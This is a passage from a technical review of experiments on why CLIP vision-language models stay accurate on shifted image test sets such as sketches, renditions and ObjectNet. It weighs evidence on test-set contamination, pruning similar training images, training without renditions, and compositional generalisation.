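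Feuer and colleagues use broader evidence to argue that architecture affects robustness. They collected results for more than 650 models and found that some newer designs, trained on ImageNet alone, do far better under shift than older ones. They also say that the linear trend no longer holds for every model and every shift. Their main comparison, between a 2014 network and a 2021 one, again uses raw accuracy, so it doesn't separate robustness from general progress. In their controlled runs on JANuS, a small vision transformer was less accurate than a ResNet-50 on both ordinary and shifted images. Architecture clearly affects accuracy under shift, and new designs may deviate from the linear trend, but neither study shows a deviation that could explain CLIP's.

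### Which property of the images

Across the experiments, the gain depends on the training data, not on the captions, prompts or contrastive loss, but it is less clear which property of the data matters. Fang and colleagues credit the diversity of web images, but they compared whole datasets and never varied diversity alone. Nguyen and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that more diverse data makes a model more robust. Combining six sources surely makes a dataset more varied, but models trained on the mixture were less robust than models trained on the best single source.

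Resemblance between the training and test images fits the pattern better. Shutterstock, the best source for sketches, sells vector drawings and illustrations alongside photographs. RedCaps, the best source for ObjectNet's household objects, consists mostly of photographs that Reddit users posted. In an especially suggestive comparison from Feuer and colleagues' results, replacing the OpenImages photographs with LAION images hardly changed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-A, but raised it by 12.5 points on sketches and 12.1 on renditions. The LAION part is larger, but a benefit from size alone should have appeared on the photographs as well. Better captions or cleaner labels should also have helped on every test set.

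All these experiments except Santurkar and colleagues' use ImageNet as the reference, so Shi and colleagues' objection that ImageNet understates the accuracy of web-trained models applies to them. The ImageNet-Captions result is equally consistent with this objection, since a model trained on ImageNet's own photographs would not benefit from a mismatch between its training data and the reference.

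The differences among the six sources are harder to explain in this way. The source that leads on sketches is not the one that leads on ObjectNet, and the sources' lines coincide on ImageNetV2. If ImageNet understated the accuracy of models from each source by a fixed amount on the logit scale, correcting the error would move each source's line sideways by that amount, and the source with the largest error would appear the most robust on every shifted test set. Such an error may contribute to the gap between web-trained and ImageNet-trained models, but it cannot by itself produce rankings that change with the kind of picture in the test.

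## Removing training images that closely resemble the test images

CLIP may do well on sketches and other unusual pictures because its training data included the same pictures it is tested on. Its training images and much of the test material both come from the public web. Sample contamination means that the training data contain copies or near-copies of test images. Domain contamination, which is broader, means that the training data contain different images of the same kind, such as other sketches. Researchers have tested for sample contamination by searching the training data for copies, and also by deleting close matches and training again.

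### Searching for copies

The share of test images that have copies in the training data limits how much those copies can inflate a model's score. If that share is p, and the model's accuracy is a₁ on the copied images and a₀ on the rest, its overall accuracy is p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀, so the copies add p·(a₁ − a₀). On ImageNet-Sketch, OpenAI's best CLIP model scored 60.2% and the ResNet-101 scored 25.2%. If CLIP were no better than the ResNet-101 on new sketches and perfect on copied ones, 47% of the test set would have to be copied to produce that lead.

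OpenAI found far less overlap than that. Deleting all copies before training would have required knowing every future test set, so OpenAI measured the overlap afterwards on 35 datasets. Its researchers first searched with CLIP's own image vectors, but these were unsuitable because different footballs, or different flowers of the same species, had almost identical vectors. Two copies of a furry or striped texture could also have quite different vectors if different software had resized them. The researchers instead trained a separate ResNet-50 to match images with altered versions of themselves, such as cropped, rotated, compressed or recoloured ones. They checked the closest matches by hand and chose a threshold for each dataset, then compared CLIP's accuracy on the whole test set with its accuracy on the images without a match.

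The median overlap was 2.2%. Overlap shifted accuracy by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets, and the largest estimated gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. Country211, which tests whether a model can recognise the country where a photograph was taken, had the most overlap (21.5%) but gained only 0.2 points. The training captions of the copied photographs often didn't mention the location, and so didn't reveal the answer. ObjectNet had no overlap because its photographs are newer than CLIP's training data, so copies cannot explain CLIP's lead of almost 40 points over the ResNet-101 on that dataset.

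OpenAI could not check how many copies its detector missed among the 400 million training images. The matched images may also differ in difficulty from the rest, which would hide or mimic the effect of training on them. In one video dataset, many of the matches were black transition frames, and CLIP's accuracy was about 20 points lower on the matches than on the rest.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* calls OpenAI's analysis "not rigorous" because it assumes that the matched images have the same distribution as the test set. In the paper's own tests, deleting matched images from the test sets lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 and raised it on Stylized ImageNet, a synthetic test set of ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of artworks. The paper concludes that overlap could explain at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts.

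This evidence is weak. OpenAI had also scored CLIP on test sets with the matches removed, so the new test differs mainly in its detector. It uses a CLIP image encoder, the kind of detector that OpenAI had rejected. Such a detector probably deletes typical views of common objects along with true copies, and typical views are easy for any model. A lower score on the remaining images would indicate contamination only if ImageNet classifiers did not show the same drop. The researchers also had to search YFCC100M, a public Flickr collection, because OpenAI had not released its training data. OpenAI had used only a filtered part of YFCC100M, and that part supplied 3.7% of CLIP's training pairs. Of the ImageNet variants, CLIP gains least on ImageNetV2, so a drop there is little evidence about its gains on sketches.

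LAION's data are public, which allows a more direct search. Cherti and colleagues compared perceptual hashes, short codes that summarise the coarse pattern of an image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted a test image as duplicated if its CLIP vector was within 0.05 of a training image's vector. The table gives the percentage of each test set with a match.

| Test set | ImageNet training set, CLIP vectors | LAION-400M, CLIP vectors | LAION-400M, hashes |
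|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 2.67 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1.35 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.04 | 3.1 | 5.15 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.99 | 3.80 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| ObjectNet | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Both methods find the most copies for ImageNet-Sketch, but far fewer than 47%. When Cherti and colleagues deleted the matched images from the test sets, the accuracy of their ViT-H/14 went from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R and from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch. Some matches were false, typically pictures with a plain background, which many sketches have. The ViT-H/14 was trained on the larger LAION-2B, so the search of LAION-400M may have missed some copies in its training data.

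Model developers carried out most of the early checks. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025), an independent audit, found matches in LAION-400M for 2,281 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. An OpenCLIP model scored 67.65% on those images and 53.54% on the others. The paper treats the difference as evidence of memorisation, although many of the matches show the same object in another pose, and an object people photograph often may be easier to recognise. Even if memorisation caused the whole difference, it would account for only 0.64 points of the model's 54.18% overall accuracy, because so few images had matches. The audit did not cover ImageNet's shifted variants.

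Copies of test images in the training set can also lower a score. Ramos and colleagues found that 789 ImageNet validation images have identical copies in ImageNet's training set, but 778 of these copies have a different label. A ResNet-50 classified only 29% of those 778 images correctly, and leaving all 789 out of the validation set raised its accuracy from 80.37% to 81.18%. Exact duplicates within ImageNet therefore seem to reduce the scores of ImageNet classifiers slightly.

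The counts are uncertain because they depend heavily on the detector. Ramos and colleagues found 2,281 matches and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found 70, although both searched nearly the same LAION images for the same validation photographs. They used different CLIP encoders but nominally the same cut-off. Within ImageNet, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports 269 validation images with near-duplicates in the training set after manual review, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues found 1,336 with a CLIP search. Part of that gap probably arises because the manual review treats exact duplicates separately.

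Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, removed the copies before training, using a better detector. On a benchmark of altered images, with 90% of reported matches correct in both cases, their detector found 80% of the copies and a CLIP encoder found 2%. They used their detector to delete matches with any of their evaluation sets from a pool of web images. A ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million pairs from this pool scored 76.3% on ImageNet and averaged 65.7% on its shifted variants, slightly above the 75.5% and 64.9% of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which was trained on the same number of pairs. Their CLIP models also lie above the line of the ImageNet-trained models. The two datasets differ in much more than the removal of copies, so this comparison does not measure how much the copies contributed. But if copies were the main source of CLIP's gains, these models should have lost most of those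 gains.

### From copies to close relatives

A training image can help a model recognise a test image without being a copy of it. For example, a LAION drawing of a violin might have the same viewpoint and line style as a test sketch of another violin, which would make the sketch much easier to recognise. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore tried to remove every LAION image that resembles a test image more closely than any ImageNet image does.

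They measure resemblance by the cosine similarity of two images' vectors from a CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16+. Writing e(x) for the vector of image x, the similarity of a test image t to its nearest neighbour in a training set D is

s(t, D) = max over x in D of cos(e(t), e(x)).

This number correlates closely with accuracy. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified about 35% of the test sketches whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a similarity close to 1. The relationship may not be causal, because a sketch with many similar training images may also be conventional and easy to classify.

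To test whether similar training images affect CLIP's accuracy, researchers deleted images from LAION-200M and retrained the model. LAION-200M is LAION-400M without its internal duplicates and near-duplicates, and training on it instead lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of the six ImageNet test sets. Deleting the images most similar to the test sketches lowered accuracy on sketches much faster than deleting the same number at random. Deleting the 100 million least similar images raised it from 48.6% to 50.2%. The researchers also tested the models on two sets of digits, in case the most similar images were simply the best for any purpose. Deleting the images closest to ImageNet's test sets sometimes raised accuracy on digits, which counts against that explanation.

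These deletions were very large, and the main experiment is more selective. For 98% of the test sketches and 88% of the images in ImageNet-R, the nearest neighbour is in LAION-400M and not in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet's own validation photographs, this is true of only 17%. The researchers wanted to remove exactly this advantage, so for every test image t they deleted each LAION image x with

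cos(e(t), e(x)) > s(t, ImageNet).

The cut-off for each test image is its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image. If that similarity is 0.6 for a sketch, every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to the sketch is removed. If it is 0.8, LAION images at 0.7 stay unless they are too close to another test image. The researchers also added ImageNet's training images to the data, with captions such as "a photo of a dog". The closest training image to each test image is then equally similar for the retrained CLIP model and an ImageNet classifier.

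### Retraining without the close relatives

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each version of the data. The table gives each model's zero-shot accuracy in per cent. For the last row, they applied the rule to all six test sets at once.

| Test images used for the deletion | LAION images deleted (millions) | ImageNet | Sketch | R | V2 | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
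| None | 0 | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 59.70 | 23.33 | 43.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 59.52 | 22.70 | 44.12 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 59.60 | 23.44 | 45.08 |
| All six test sets | 12.4 | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 58.61 | 22.15 | 44.39 |

Removing the training images that closely resemble the test sketches lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points. According to the baseline fit from Fang and colleagues, a model with 68.34% accuracy on ImageNet should score about 14% on the sketches. The retrained model scored 44.78%, so its effective robustness was still about 31 points, down from about 36. The removed images account for roughly 15% of the original effective robustness in percentage points, or 12% on the logit scale.

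The loss is still large for such a small deletion. The 8.3 million images are about 4% of the training data, whereas deleting the half of LAION-200M least similar to the test images had not reduced performance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues accept that highly similar images clearly contribute to CLIP's performance, but do not consider them the main factor.

Deleting images for one of the two rendition sets also lowered accuracy on the other, as expected given the overlap between them. Removing the images close to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.6 points, about as much as removing the images close to ImageNet-R itself (3.4 points). For each of the other four test sets, the rule removed fewer than 400,000 images, and accuracy on that set changed by at most 0.34 points. LAION adds few close matches to the photographic variants beyond those already in ImageNet, so this kind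 of resemblance can explain very little of CLIP's advantage on them.

The result does not depend on the added ImageNet images. When CLIP was trained without them, removing the training images that closely resembled the sketches lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 48.61% to 43.22%. The model trained on the remaining images scored 61.55% on ImageNet. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scored 77.21% on ImageNet but only 27.58% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP remained well ahead on sketches despite being much less accurate on ordinary photographs.

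### What the deletion left in place

The experiment makes it very unlikely that near-copies produce CLIP's surplus. The size of the remaining surplus is less certain, because the 14% prediction comes from a line that uses ImageNet as the only ID test set. A multi-ID baseline like Shi and colleagues' would probably predict more than 14%. Adding ImageNet's photographs to the training data weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because they make up less than 1% of the training images. The objection doesn't apply to the 5.4-point loss. The models trained with and without the deleted images have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, so any reasonable baseline would predict nearly the same score for both.

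Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a CLIP encoder to choose which images to delete, and they say they cannot guarantee that it found all the highly similar ones. They repeated part of the analysis with a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. The nearest-neighbour similarities from the two encoders had rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.93, including 0.87 for the sketches. This shows that the choice between these two encoders matters little, but both could miss the same similar images.

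CLIP encoders did poorly at finding altered copies in *DataComp*'s comparison, where a copy needed a similarity of at least 0.96 to be detected. That weakness matters less here, because a copy only had to be closer to the test sketch than the nearest ImageNet image was, and for all but 0.04% of the sketches that image was too distant to count as a near-duplicate. A more serious worry is that CLIP's vectors reflect what a picture shows more than how it looks. An ImageNet photograph of a violin could then count as quite close to a sketch of a violin, which would raise the similarity needed for removal and let many LAION sketches stay. ImageNet's few drawings would have the same effect for the test sketches they resemble.

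The rule also equalises the distance to the nearest neighbour but not the number of neighbours. After the deletion for ImageNet-Sketch, about 8.9 million of the LAION images left for retraining had a similarity above 90% of the cut-off, 68 times as many as the 131,000 in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect these images to have a large influence on CLIP's performance.

Most importantly, the rule removed only images that closely resembled a test image, so millions of renditions stayed in the data. It might delete the sketches of dogs that resemble a test sketch of a dog but leave sketches of cats, cars and violins. CLIP could learn what drawings look like from these renditions and what dogs look like from photographs, then combine the two. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether it does this. They attribute the remaining performance to the scale and diversity of the data, but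 only by elimination, since they varied neither property separately. Domain contamination, meaning the presence of renditions in the training data, would explain the result equally well.

Testing that explanation requires removing the whole domain from the training data, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues initially considered impractical. It would take an almost perfect classifier of sketches, and it is unclear whether a tattoo, or a small drawing on an object in a photograph, should count as a sketch. They nevertheless attempted it a year later by training CLIP on LAION images without renditions.

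## Training CLIP without sketches, paintings and other renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated LAION's photographs from its renditions and trained CLIP on the photographs alone. They then compared the resulting model with CLIP models trained on the same number of images, some of them renditions.

### Sorting LAION by style

They classify images by texture. An image counts as natural if it preserves the fine texture of what it shows, so grainy old photographs and realistic computer graphics qualify. It counts as a rendition if its textures are flat or simplified, as in most cartoons and sketches. They label images "ambiguous" if they mix the two or fit neither, such as a tattoo on a visible hand or a page of text.

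One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by hand. The team also labelled 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets: ImageNet's validation set, its five variants and the six parts of DomainNet. DomainNet contains pictures in 345 classes and six styles. The styles are photographs, paintings, clipart, infographics, sketches and rough doodles called "quickdraws". Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93% of them.

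The researchers then used 13,000 of the labelled LAION images to train two classifiers, one to find natural images and one to find renditions. To keep the datasets clean, they set each classifier's confidence threshold to give 98% precision, meaning that 98% of the validation images it selected belonged to the class. At that threshold, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions. The researchers ran them on all of LAION-200M to produce LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The remaining 127 million images, almost two thirds of the total, went into neither dataset.

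Of the 19,000 hand-labeled images, 4,978 (26%) were renditions. This suggests that LAION contains far more renditions than the classifiers find, which is 7.9% at the strict threshold and 13.9% at the looser one.

By the same classifiers' count, the earlier pruning had removed only about a quarter of LAION's clear renditions. In the version pruned for all six ImageNet test sets, at least 6.4% of the images, or about 12 million, were still renditions. ImageNet's own few drawings seem to make little difference. Results did not differ noticeably between ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet images that had passed a natural-image filter and those trained on equally large random samples of ImageNet.

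The test sets also mixed natural images with renditions. Of 1,000 hand-labelled images from ImageNet-R, 859 were renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. In DomainNet's painting section, 101 of 1,000 were natural, and in its photograph section 111 were renditions. A model that could not recognise drawings could still gain points on a rendition test from the photographs in it. The researchers therefore ran their classifiers on the test sets too and kept only the clear cases, which left 15,847 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images and 34,564 of ImageNet-Sketch's 50,889. ImageNet-R includes sculptures, toys and embroidery, which are heavily textured, so its cleaned version probably has a larger share of flat pictures than the original.

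### The comparison at equal size

For the main comparison, the researchers trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models from scratch on 57 million images each. They trained one on LAION-Natural, one on a random sample of LAION-200M, and two on versions of LAION-Natural with 13 or 16 million images replaced by renditions. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent. "Natural" averages the ImageNet validation set, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and DomainNet's photographs, and "rendition" averages ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's other five styles.

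| Training data | Natural, original tests | Rendition, original tests | Natural, cleaned tests | Rendition, cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| 13 million renditions swapped in | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million renditions swapped in | 36.92 | 41.46 | 38.58 | 42.07 |

On the cleaned tests, CLIP correctly classified 17.81% of the renditions when trained on natural images, compared with 39.58% when trained on a random sample. The model trained on natural images was slightly more accurate on natural images than the one trained on the random sample, so the drop was specific to renditions.

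The swaps are better evidence for the cause than the comparison with a random LAION sample, which differs from LAION-Natural in also containing ambiguous images and photographs about which the classifier was less certain. The swapped datasets contain neither. Exchanging 13 million photographs for renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point, so clear renditions alone are enough to restore the accuracy on renditions that models trained on LAION-Natural lack.

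Cleaning the test sets mainly affected the model trained without renditions. Its score on renditions fell from 21.98% to 17.81%, while the scores of the other three models changed by about a percentage point or less. Photographs in the rendition test sets had apparently inflated its original score.

The researchers repeated the comparison between LAION-Natural and random LAION samples at 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. At every size, the model trained on natural images was only about 0.4 times as accurate as the model trained on the random sample on most of the cleaned rendition sets. On the natural ones, it was about as accurate or more accurate.

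An accuracy of 17.81% is still far above chance, which is below 1% on all these tests, so CLIP does learn something about drawings from photographs. Some of this accuracy may be due to leakage, since at 98% precision about a million images in LAION-Natural would not be natural, and some of those could be drawings. But a further experiment suggests that the transfer is partly real. The researchers added growing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of natural images and found that models with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. CLIP seems to learn much about objects from photographs that helps it with drawings once it has seen some drawings. Each added rendition still helped far more than each added natural image. The researchers recommend between one and three natural images per rendition for the best overall accuracy, although the caption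 of their plot gives the inverse ratio.

### The surplus on photographs remains

The researchers also measured effective robustness against a baseline of ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, and the results depended on the kind of shift. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the models trained on LAION-Natural had the lowest effective robustness of all the CLIP models and were much closer to the baseline than those trained on LAION-Rendition. But on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the LAION-Natural models were as far above the baseline as ordinary LAION models.

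These results appear only as plots, so the remaining surplus on renditions can't be stated exactly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say the models' generalisation drops to levels similar to those of ImageNet-trained models, which is a somewhat stronger claim than "much closer". The size of the loss is easier to estimate, because the models trained on LAION-Natural and on the random sample are about equally accurate on photographs. A baseline built on photographs would therefore predict about the same accuracy on renditions for both, so most of the 22-point difference between them on renditions is a difference in effective robustness.

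Domain contamination accounts for most of CLIP's advantage on drawings and paintings but none of its advantage on photographs, so much of the overall gain remains unexplained. In the original comparison with a ResNet-101, OpenAI's CLIP led by almost 40 points on ObjectNet and by 74 on ImageNet-A, and neither test contains many renditions that a training set rich in drawings could have prepared it for.

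In the plots, CLIP models trained only on LAION-Rendition, which contains hardly any clear photographs, have about the same effective robustness on the photographic shifts as the other CLIP models. A rich variety of training photographs is therefore unlikely to explain these models' robustness. Unlike the ResNets, none of the CLIP models trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet's validation set may understate their ability relative to the ResNets'. This fits the objection behind the multi-ID measure. The evidence is only suggestive, however, because models trained on renditions are weak on all photographs, and effective robustness can mislead at low accuracy.

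The experiment also does not prove that the surplus on photographs is free of contamination, because it removed only one domain. LAION-Natural may well contain many photographs like those in ObjectNet, which show household objects in cluttered rooms or at odd angles, and nobody has filtered those out. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to other domains, but they concede that some shifts would be hard to characterise well enough to train a classifier. An unusual viewpoint is harder to identify than a sketch because what counts as unusual depends on the object.

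### How far the result extends

No published study appears to have applied the multi-ID measure of Shi and colleagues to models trained with a domain removed. For renditions, doing so would probably change little if the second ID test set contained only photographs. Models trained with and without renditions perform alike on photographs, so the measure would predict similar accuracy for both and could not explain a gap of 22 points. If the second test set were a random sample of LAION, the measure could explain part of the gap, but only because the sample would include some renditions. The measure would be more informative for ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, where it could show whether models trained on LAION-Natural keep any effective robustness when ImageNet is no longer the only ID test set.

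All the CLIP models in the experiment use the ViT-B/32 architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that other architectures would behave similarly, because earlier work found that models trained on the same data have similar effective robustness whatever their architecture. This inference is reasonable, but they did not test it.

The discarded images, which mix natural and stylised elements, are a larger uncertainty. A photograph of a T-shirt with a cartoon on it, for example, could be especially useful for teaching a model that the two styles depict the same things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect such images to improve accuracy considerably, but they left the question for later work. Real web datasets contain many of these images, so the split between LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition may understate how well CLIP would perform if only the pure drawings were missing. Mayilvahanan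 and colleagues also did not match the objects in the two datasets. If LAION-Natural had too few images of certain objects, a model trained on it would miss them in drawings for a reason other than style. But it should then miss them in photographs too, and its accuracy on photographs held up.

The third limit is scale. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs, seven times as many as LAION-Natural contains. Two findings support extending the result to that size. The relative loss on renditions stayed the same as the training set grew 14-fold, from 4 to 57 million images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* also reports that changing the size of the training set without changing its distribution does not affect effective robustness. A sudden recovery between 57 and 400 million natural images would therefore be surprising, but the experiment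 cannot exclude it.

Training at that scale is too expensive for most groups. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead tried to make a trained CLIP model forget a domain. It continued the model's training on 595,000 captioned images while pushing the image encoder to give DomainNet pictures the same kind of vectors as random noise. Adding this forgetting step to the continued training lowered accuracy on DomainNet's sketches from 57.2% to 45.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 31.5% to 30.7%, a smaller drop than on ImageNet itself (52.0% to 48.8%). The model had forgotten something about DomainNet but very little about sketches in general, so this method is a poor substitute for retraining when the aim is to find out how much CLIP's performance depends on the sketches in its training data.

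### Unseen styles and unseen combinations

LAION-Natural lacks every kind of rendition. A model that has seen paintings and clipart might still recognise sketches without having seen any, which is called domain generalisation. Or a model that has seen photographs of dogs and sketches of cats might recognise a sketch of a dog, which is called compositional generalisation. The pruning experiment left this second possibility open.

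In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) built small training sets to test both kinds of generalization. They started with photographs from ImageNet-Captions and DomainNet and added selected parts of DomainNet's other five styles. Each test used images of the same 15 classes, such as banana, lion and saxophone, in a single style, and the model had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. For a given test style, they kept the training sets similar in size, so a model trained on more styles did not simply see more images.

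The table gives the percentage accuracy of CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, averaged over three training runs. "Other styles" means the four non-photographic styles that are not being tested, with all the classes included.

| Training data | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraws | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photographs and other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
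| Photographs and the test style without the 15 classes | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Photographs, other styles and the test style without the 15 classes | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| Photographs, all styles and all classes | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, although the model had never trained on DomainNet's sketches. This closed 43% of the gap to a model trained on sketches of the tested classes, and the figure for clipart is nearly the same. Accuracy on paintings did not improve, and accuracy on infographics rose by less than two points.

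Kempf and colleagues conclude that domain diversity improves generalisation, but their results also show that the choice of domains matters. When they added styles one at a time, clipart and paintings improved performance on sketches the most, while infographics and quickdraws helped little or slightly hurt it. Sketches were the most useful addition for clipart. This agrees with the earlier comparisons of web datasets, where resemblance to the test images seemed to matter more than variety.

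The third and fourth rows are more surprising, because training on sketches of the other 330 classes gave no benefit for the 15 missing ones, even though it should teach a model what sketches look like. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assign every sketch to one of the 330 classes that appeared as sketches in training. To test this, they replaced these sketches with ones from ImageNet-Sketch whose classes do not occur in DomainNet and so were not possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, which closed about 70% of the gap between the photographs-only model and the model trained on everything.

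So CLIP can combine a style and an object it has only seen separately, but an unlucky selection of training classes can hide this ability. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the ability explains why the pruned LAION models did so well on sketches, since those models had still seen many other drawings. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the pruning probably left many less similar sketches of the same classes, so the LAION models did not have to rely on new combinations alone.

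CLIP clearly failed to generalize to quickdraws, which are quick doodles. A model trained on all the other styles and on doodles of 330 classes correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles from the 15 classes it had not seen in that style. Captions that name the style could have caused this by teaching CLIP to represent doodles separately from other pictures, so Kempf and colleagues also tried captions without style names. This brought the final image vectors of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on those 15 classes was even lower, at 0.7%.

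They then compared the sets of neurons that contribute most to recognising the same object in different styles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of these sets averaged 0.218 between doodles and the other styles, and 0.268 among the other styles. They suggest that the encoder processes doodles along a partly separate route, which can be trained only on the classes that appear as doodles in the training data. The difference is modest, and a correlation does not establish that sharing more neurons across styles would make the model generalise.

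The models are small, the base dataset contains roughly half a million images, and a single test uses only 15 classes. Kempf and colleagues repeated the tests on sketches and clipart with two transformer encoders and with SigLIP, a variant of CLIP's loss function, and found similar trends. They also replaced ImageNet-Captions with CC-12M. Without any added renditions, accuracy on sketches was 48.3%, compared with 19.6% for the corresponding ImageNet-Captions model. Adding the other styles raised the CC-12M figure only to 51.2%. They attribute this to the many sketches and clipart images already in CC-12M, which would make it a second web dataset with domain contamination. But CC-12M is also many times larger than ImageNet-Captions, so those images may not explain the whole difference.

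Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures improved similarly. Adding other styles to the photographs raised a supervised ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 15.0% to 27.4%, a slightly larger gain than CLIP's. CLIP did better than the classifier when the training data included some of the test style, scoring 28.1% against 22.2% on sketches. Kempf and colleagues think richer captions may explain this advantage, but varied styles improve accuracy even without captions.

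### Words that occur together in captions

An image combines an object with a style, and often with other objects. In a web dataset, some objects constantly appear together and others never do. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, asked whether CLIP recognises a familiar object less reliably when it appears in an unfamiliar pairing.

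They counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, keeping the 21,718 that occur more than 10,000 times, and computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ].

Here p(a) is the probability that a caption contains word a, and p(a, b) is the probability that it contains both words. PMI is zero if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often. Suppose "dog" is in 1% of captions and "broom" is in 0.1%. By chance, both would appear in 0.001% of captions. If both actually appear in 0.0005%, the ratio is one half and the PMI is −0.69 with natural logarithms. Dividing by the separate frequencies matters because a rare pair often consists of rare words, and CLIP is known to be worse at rare concepts.

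Qu and Xie chose 200,000 pairs of an ImageNet class and another word. For each pair, a language model wrote a caption and an image generator produced an image from it. They then tested whether a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet class. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the pairs' pointwise mutual information (PMI), and was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Each image is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so a correlation this high presumably describes averages over many images. The accuracy gap shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points for the smallest model to 13.4 for the largest.

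An image generator may also struggle with odd combinations and draw the object badly, so Qu and Xie ran a second test on real ImageNet photographs, pasting a small picture of another object at a random position in each. The gap between common and uncommon pairings was still 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75. Bad drawing cannot explain this gap, because the main object is intact in every photograph. Fine-tuning CLIP on such edited photographs shrank the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs but made almost no difference on the generated scenes, so the model had learned to handle pasted objects rather than unusual pairings in general.

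An object that often appears with a class may also help CLIP identify that class. If brooms usually appear with one class of object, a broom in the picture is evidence for that class, and part of the measured gap then comes from higher accuracy on typical scenes rather than lower accuracy on strange ones. Qu and Xie did not run ImageNet-trained classifiers on the same images, so their study shows that CLIP depends on context, but not whether it does so more or less than the models it is compared with when measuring effective robustness.

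Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. From two standard sets of captioned photographs, they selected the cases whose objects had each appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. CLIP did nearly as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones when finding the right photograph for a caption, and somewhat worse when finding the right caption for a photograph. How often the individual objects occurred in training predicted its success. They averaged these frequencies with a geometric mean, in which one rare object pulls the average down, and concluded that the rarest objects limit how well CLIP handles a new combination.

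The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wiedemer and colleagues count a photograph of five known objects as new if the five never occurred together, even if every pair among them did, and they acknowledge that they did not examine the pairs. Such a photograph is less novel than one showing an object next to something it rarely or never accompanies. The tasks also differ. In Wiedemer and colleagues' main results, a search succeeds if the right item is among the first ten, and every object that CLIP recognises helps to narrow the search. In Qu and Xie's test, CLIP has to name one object, and the second object can only make this easier or harder.

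This dependence on context may help explain the effective robustness on photographs that remained after renditions were removed from the training data. ObjectNet's photographers placed household objects against random backgrounds, and a model would classify such scenes more accurately if its training photographs had shown the objects in many surroundings. LAION-Natural kept those photographs. One could test this explanation directly by removing particular pairings of object and setting from the training data, as Kempf and colleagues did with object and style, and then measuring accuracy on ObjectNet.

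## Test sets designed for web-trained models, and shifts beyond the usual variants

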